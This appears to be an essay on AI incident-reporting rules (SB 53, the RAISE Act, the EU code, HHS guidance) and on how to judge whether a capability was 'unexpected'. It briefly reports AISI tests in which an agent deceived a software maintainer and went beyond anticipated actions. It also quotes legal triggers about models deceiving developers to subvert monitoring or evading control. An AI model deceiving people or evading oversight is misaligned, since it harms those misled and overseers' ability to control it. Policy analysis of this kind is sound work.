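Reporting and blame also give the developer opposite incentives. Listing a capability as expected spares the developer an urgent report but proves that it knew about the capability. The risk of blame may not be enough to keep developers from padding their lists. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation and nuclear power. It reports that systems aimed at both learning and accountability are rare, because the two goals often require opposite designs. For example, a voluntary channel to a regulator fails if the people who should use it fear a fine. The paper suggests that pursuing both goals may take separate systems.

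If they are right, a developer's statement in a report that a capability was unexpected shouldn't establish or rule out fault. Similarly, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though the law firm is unsure whether this will hold in practice.

A warning about the limits of prediction needs evidence that the whole field was wrong. The developer's surprise isn't enough, because a careless company can be surprised by something that everyone else knew. Recorded forecasts are the best evidence for this purpose, and the trend can be used to check them.

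One surprising event is weak evidence that forecasters are poor unless somebody chose the event in advance. Suppose that forecasters are either well calibrated or so poor that events they rate at 5% happen 25% of the time. If an analyst picks one of these events beforehand and it happens, the odds that the forecasters are poor rise fivefold. Now suppose that a journalist watches a hundred independent events rated at 5% and writes about the first to happen. The chance that at least one will happen is 99.4% with well-calibrated forecasters and almost exactly 100% with poor ones, so the story raises the odds by a factor of only 1.006. A convincing warning therefore needs the full list of forecasts, including those for unlikely events that did not happen.

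### What current rules use as a trigger

The main AI reporting rules do not use surprise as a trigger. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires companies that train the largest models to report any "critical safety incident". The law defines four kinds:

- access to a model's weights (its learned numbers), or modification or theft of them, without authorization, "that results in death or bodily injury";
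- "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a manner that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Every trigger except the deception clause requires actual harm. The deception clause excludes any evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", so a company need not report deception that it set out to provoke. This exclusion is the closest the triggers come to a test of surprise, but if a model deceives its developer in ordinary use and meets the rest of the clause, the company must report it even if every engineer expected it.

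The definition of a catastrophic risk does include foresight. It requires "a foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

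Read literally, the word "foreseeable" excludes from the definition any harm from a risk that nobody could have foreseen. This exclusion probably matters little in practice, because the law itself names the kinds of incident, and a developer would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen them.

There is a larger gap between the law's stated aim and its reporting triggers. California wants prompt reporting partly so that the government can respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. But a capability that emerges and hurts nobody is not normally a critical safety incident. The government may still learn of it from other documents, because large developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new model and normally send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months.

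In AISI's tests in July 2026, the agents' actions went beyond anything AISI had anticipated, but none of California's four triggers seems to apply. This is because AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and in the most serious sequence the agent deceived a software maintainer rather than its own developer.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the four triggers almost word for word. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The main difference is the deadline. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York allows 72 hours from the time the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has. Both states shorten this to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Such deadlines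 are easier to meet when the trigger is harm, because a company can often tell within three days that someone has been hurt but may need much longer to establish what its staff had expected.

Surprise could still matter under another part of these laws. Both prohibit a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk", unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer told the public that nobody had expected a dangerous ability, but its own earlier test results had described it, that claim could break the law. In New York, large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

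The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers "serious incidents" in Commitment 9. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, companies must report these incidents "within 2 to 15 days depending on the severity of the incident". The report must cover the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. The summary does not mention what anyone had expected, although investigating the root cause might well reveal it.

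Developers can also look for surprises earlier in the process. METR's (2025) example safety framework, based on the EU code and SB 53, includes open-ended testing "to discover unexpected behaviors and properties". A developer that does this testing well should have fewer surprises to report later.

Under a voluntary agreement from March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, exchange information about "capabilities of concern". *FMF Information Sharing* defines these as capabilities with "the potential to cause large-scale harm to society", and gives chemical and biological weapons, offensive hacking and model autonomy as examples. A capability can therefore qualify before anyone is hurt, which is an advantage over the state laws, and it can qualify whether or not the developer predicted it.

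### The case for ignoring surprise

These rules leave out surprise for good reasons. A victim suffers the same injury whether or not the attacker used a listed capability. Investigators can establish an injury from medical and police records, but to establish what someone expected, they need documents and an argument about how to read them. Leaving out surprise also means a developer can't make a reportable event unreportable by rewording its system card.

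Surprise is also a poor guide to danger. OpenAI had warned that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, so few people who had read the warning were surprised when those abilities were confirmed. They were still among the most dangerous capabilities that year. Similarly, a second attack of the same kind is much less surprising than the first but can do just as much damage.

However, a harm trigger applies only after somebody has died or lost property, and by then the capability may have existed for months. A regulator that wants earlier notice has to ask for reports of events that caused no serious harm, and there are far more of those. SB 53 keeps the number of reports low with very high thresholds, such as 50 deaths or serious injuries. If a legislature lowers the thresholds, it will need another way to sort the reports.

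Surprise can do that sorting. Suppose a developer records 2,000 minor misuses a year, of which 1,900 match entries in its system card. Reporting all 2,000 would make it hard to find the 100 that might show something new. Medical researchers have this problem on a large scale. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) says that in its experience the vast majority of adverse events in studies are expected, and it uses surprise as one of its filters.

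The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues for a different filter. Mandatory reports should depend on "concrete thresholds or harm categories", it says, while near misses and early warning signs belong in voluntary channels. It argues that broad reporting duties would make useful reports harder to find and discourage companies from sharing what they know.

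The Forum's members would be among the companies required to report, so they have an interest in keeping the duty narrow. Outsiders can also do little to check how well the voluntary channel works. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (2026) states that members have successfully shared information and used it to improve their safeguards, but the exchange is confidential, and the Future of Life Institute found the details of its use unclear. The worry about discouragement is still reasonable, since Wei and Heim, who don't speak for the industry, raise it too.

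### A mixed standard from medical research

HHS issued guidance in 2007 on problems in studies with human subjects. It is not binding, but it offers a more flexible definition of "unexpected" than the FDA's drug-safety rule. UNC's *Unexpected adverse event*, a glossary entry from the University of North Carolina, sets the two side by side. Whereas the FDA looks only at the company's own risk information, HHS calls an adverse event unexpected if its nature, severity or frequency is not consistent with either of two baselines:

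- the known or foreseeable risks in the study documents and in "other relevant sources of information", such as product labels;
- the "expected natural progression" of the subject's illness, together with the subject's own risk factors.

An event is thus unexpected only if neither baseline accounts for it. The guidance gives the example of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, in a study whose documents mention only a type of leukaemia. The cancer is unexpected if the subject had no risk factors for it, but it might count as expected if the subject had strong ones, even though the documents do not mention it in either case.

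Frequency makes the definition harder to apply. HHS notes that in many studies only an analysis of data from all the subjects can show that an event is happening more often than expected. Similarly, if a system card states that a model occasionally helps with fraud, a single victim can't tell that the rate has risen tenfold, but the developer may see the increase in its logs.

For AI, the system card would correspond to the study documents, outside test reports to the other sources, and the trend of comparable models roughly to the expected course of an illness. The developer's card did not mention the authorship ability in the earlier example, so that ability is unexpected under the FDA's rule. It would be expected under the mixed standard, because outside testers had described it and rival models already had it.

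The comparison with illness is weaker than it looks. When a cancer patient dies in a drug study, the disease may have caused the death, and it would have progressed without the drug. A rival model did not cause anything this model did. If burglars used one company's model, that company contributed to the burglary whether or not a competitor's model existed. SB 53 handles this well. It exempts risks from information that the public can get in similar form, but only if the information is available from "a source other than a foundation model", so a textbook counts as an alternative source and a rival language model doesn't.

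HHS also requires more than surprise for an event to count as an "unanticipated problem". The event must be unexpected, at least possibly related to the research, and a sign of greater risk than people had previously recognized. A new ability that suggested no added risk would not qualify, but a near miss can, because actual harm is not necessary. HHS recommends that researchers report the problem to the study's ethics board within one week if it is a serious adverse event, and within two weeks otherwise.

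The events at AISI would probably have met all three conditions, although they met none of California's triggers. This suggests a sensible rule for AI, under which companies would report every serious harm, expected or not, but would report a near miss only if it was unexpected and pointed to a greater risk than the documents described.

### Naming the baseline

Outside formal reporting, nobody can impose a single standard on how people use the word "unexpected". A more modest proposal is that anyone who calls a capability unexpected should state the baseline, the date and the exact capability. For example, instead of calling Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill unexpected, a writer would say that in April 2026 the model was about seven months ahead of Epoch AI's trend in cybersecurity tests since early 2025. Readers can check that statement, and those who prefer another baseline can say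 exactly where they disagree.

Critics can reply that this legitimizes cherry-picking. A developer that wants to excuse itself will cite a forecast that gave the capability little chance, and an opponent will cite a rival model that already had it. Both claims would be accurate and properly labelled. If four independent baselines each had a 30% chance of making an ordinary capability look unexpected, at least one would do so 76% of the time. Real baselines overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 30%.

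The remedy is to fix the baseline before the event or to report all four baselines afterwards. Fixing it works for recurring decisions, as in drug safety, where every company knows which document counts. It works less well for setting how specifically to describe the capability, because nobody can precisely describe a capability that nobody has imagined. In such cases, the description could be written by someone who knows what happened but hasn't seen the card, the test reports or the forecasts, and so couldn't adjust the wording to get a particular result.

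Reporting all four results takes more work and will often leave blanks, as it did for ChatGPT and DeepSeek R1. The blanks are useful because they keep a speaker from presenting a missing forecast as a failed one. A newspaper is unlikely to print four results, but it could use a more exact term than "unexpected". "Unlisted", "missed in testing", "thought unlikely" and "ahead of trend" all fit in a headline, and readers can work out from each one which record to check.

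### One incident from start to finish

Suppose burglars photograph house keys lying on café tables. They give the photographs to a language model released on 4 February, which works out the shape of each key so they can cut copies. In April they enter 14 flats, and a resident who comes home early breaks his wrist in a struggle.

An analyst who hasn't seen any of the earlier records writes the description: from one phone photograph taken three metres away, the model gives measurements that produce a working key in at least half of attempts. She sets the threshold for "unexpected" at a probability of 5%, or 4.3 bits. The developer then tests the model on 200 photographs, and it succeeds with 110, or 55%. She looks at the four baselines only after this test.

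| Baseline | Dated record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's documentation | The card of 4 February states that the model "can estimate the size of everyday objects" | Unexpected: the entry is too general |
| Independent tests | In January, testers got working keys from 12 of 40 close-up photographs but tried no greater distance | Not found, because nobody looked |
| Expert forecasts | In October, a panel gave a 10% chance that any public model would do this by the end of April | Unlikely (3.3 bits), but not below the threshold |
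| State of the art and trend | A locksmiths' association tested public models at three metres: the best scored 20% in August and gained 5 points a month | Expected: one month early |

The trend result comes from extending the association's scores. A line that starts at 20% in August and rises 5 points a month reaches 55% in March, one month after the model came out. If the distances of earlier leading models from the trend had a standard deviation of three months, about 37% of models would be at least one month early, which is only 1.4 bits of surprisal.

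In the final classification, the developer had not listed the ability in February, it was untested at this distance in January, it was considered unlikely in October, and it was close to the trend when the model came out.

Whether the developer must report the burglaries depends on the rule. SB 53 doesn't require a report. The model did what its users asked, so there was no loss of control, and although a resident was injured, the harm is far below the catastrophic threshold. The RAISE Act doesn't require one either. Under the EU code, it would depend on whether the injury and the break-ins amount to a serious incident. A rule modelled on the FDA's would require a report if it treated the injury as serious, because the card did not list the ability. One modelled on the HHS guidance would not, because the ability was close to the trend. Under the division proposed above, the developer would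 have to report if the rule counted a broken wrist as serious harm, regardless of the trend. That seems better, since lock makers and the police need the information even if AI researchers could have predicted the ability.

As for fault, the developer's internal records would show whether it knew, but it should have found out in any case. The association's published scores put the best public model at 45% in January, the outside testers had already succeeded with close-up photographs, and photographing 40 keys from farther away takes an afternoon. The developer could argue that the burglars would otherwise have used a rival model. That might reduce its share of the blame for the burglaries, but it doesn't excuse its failure to run the test.

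The incident is a poor basis for a warning about the limits of prediction. The panel had given the ability a 10% chance, and anyone who had extrapolated from the association's scores would have expected it to appear within about a month of the model's release.
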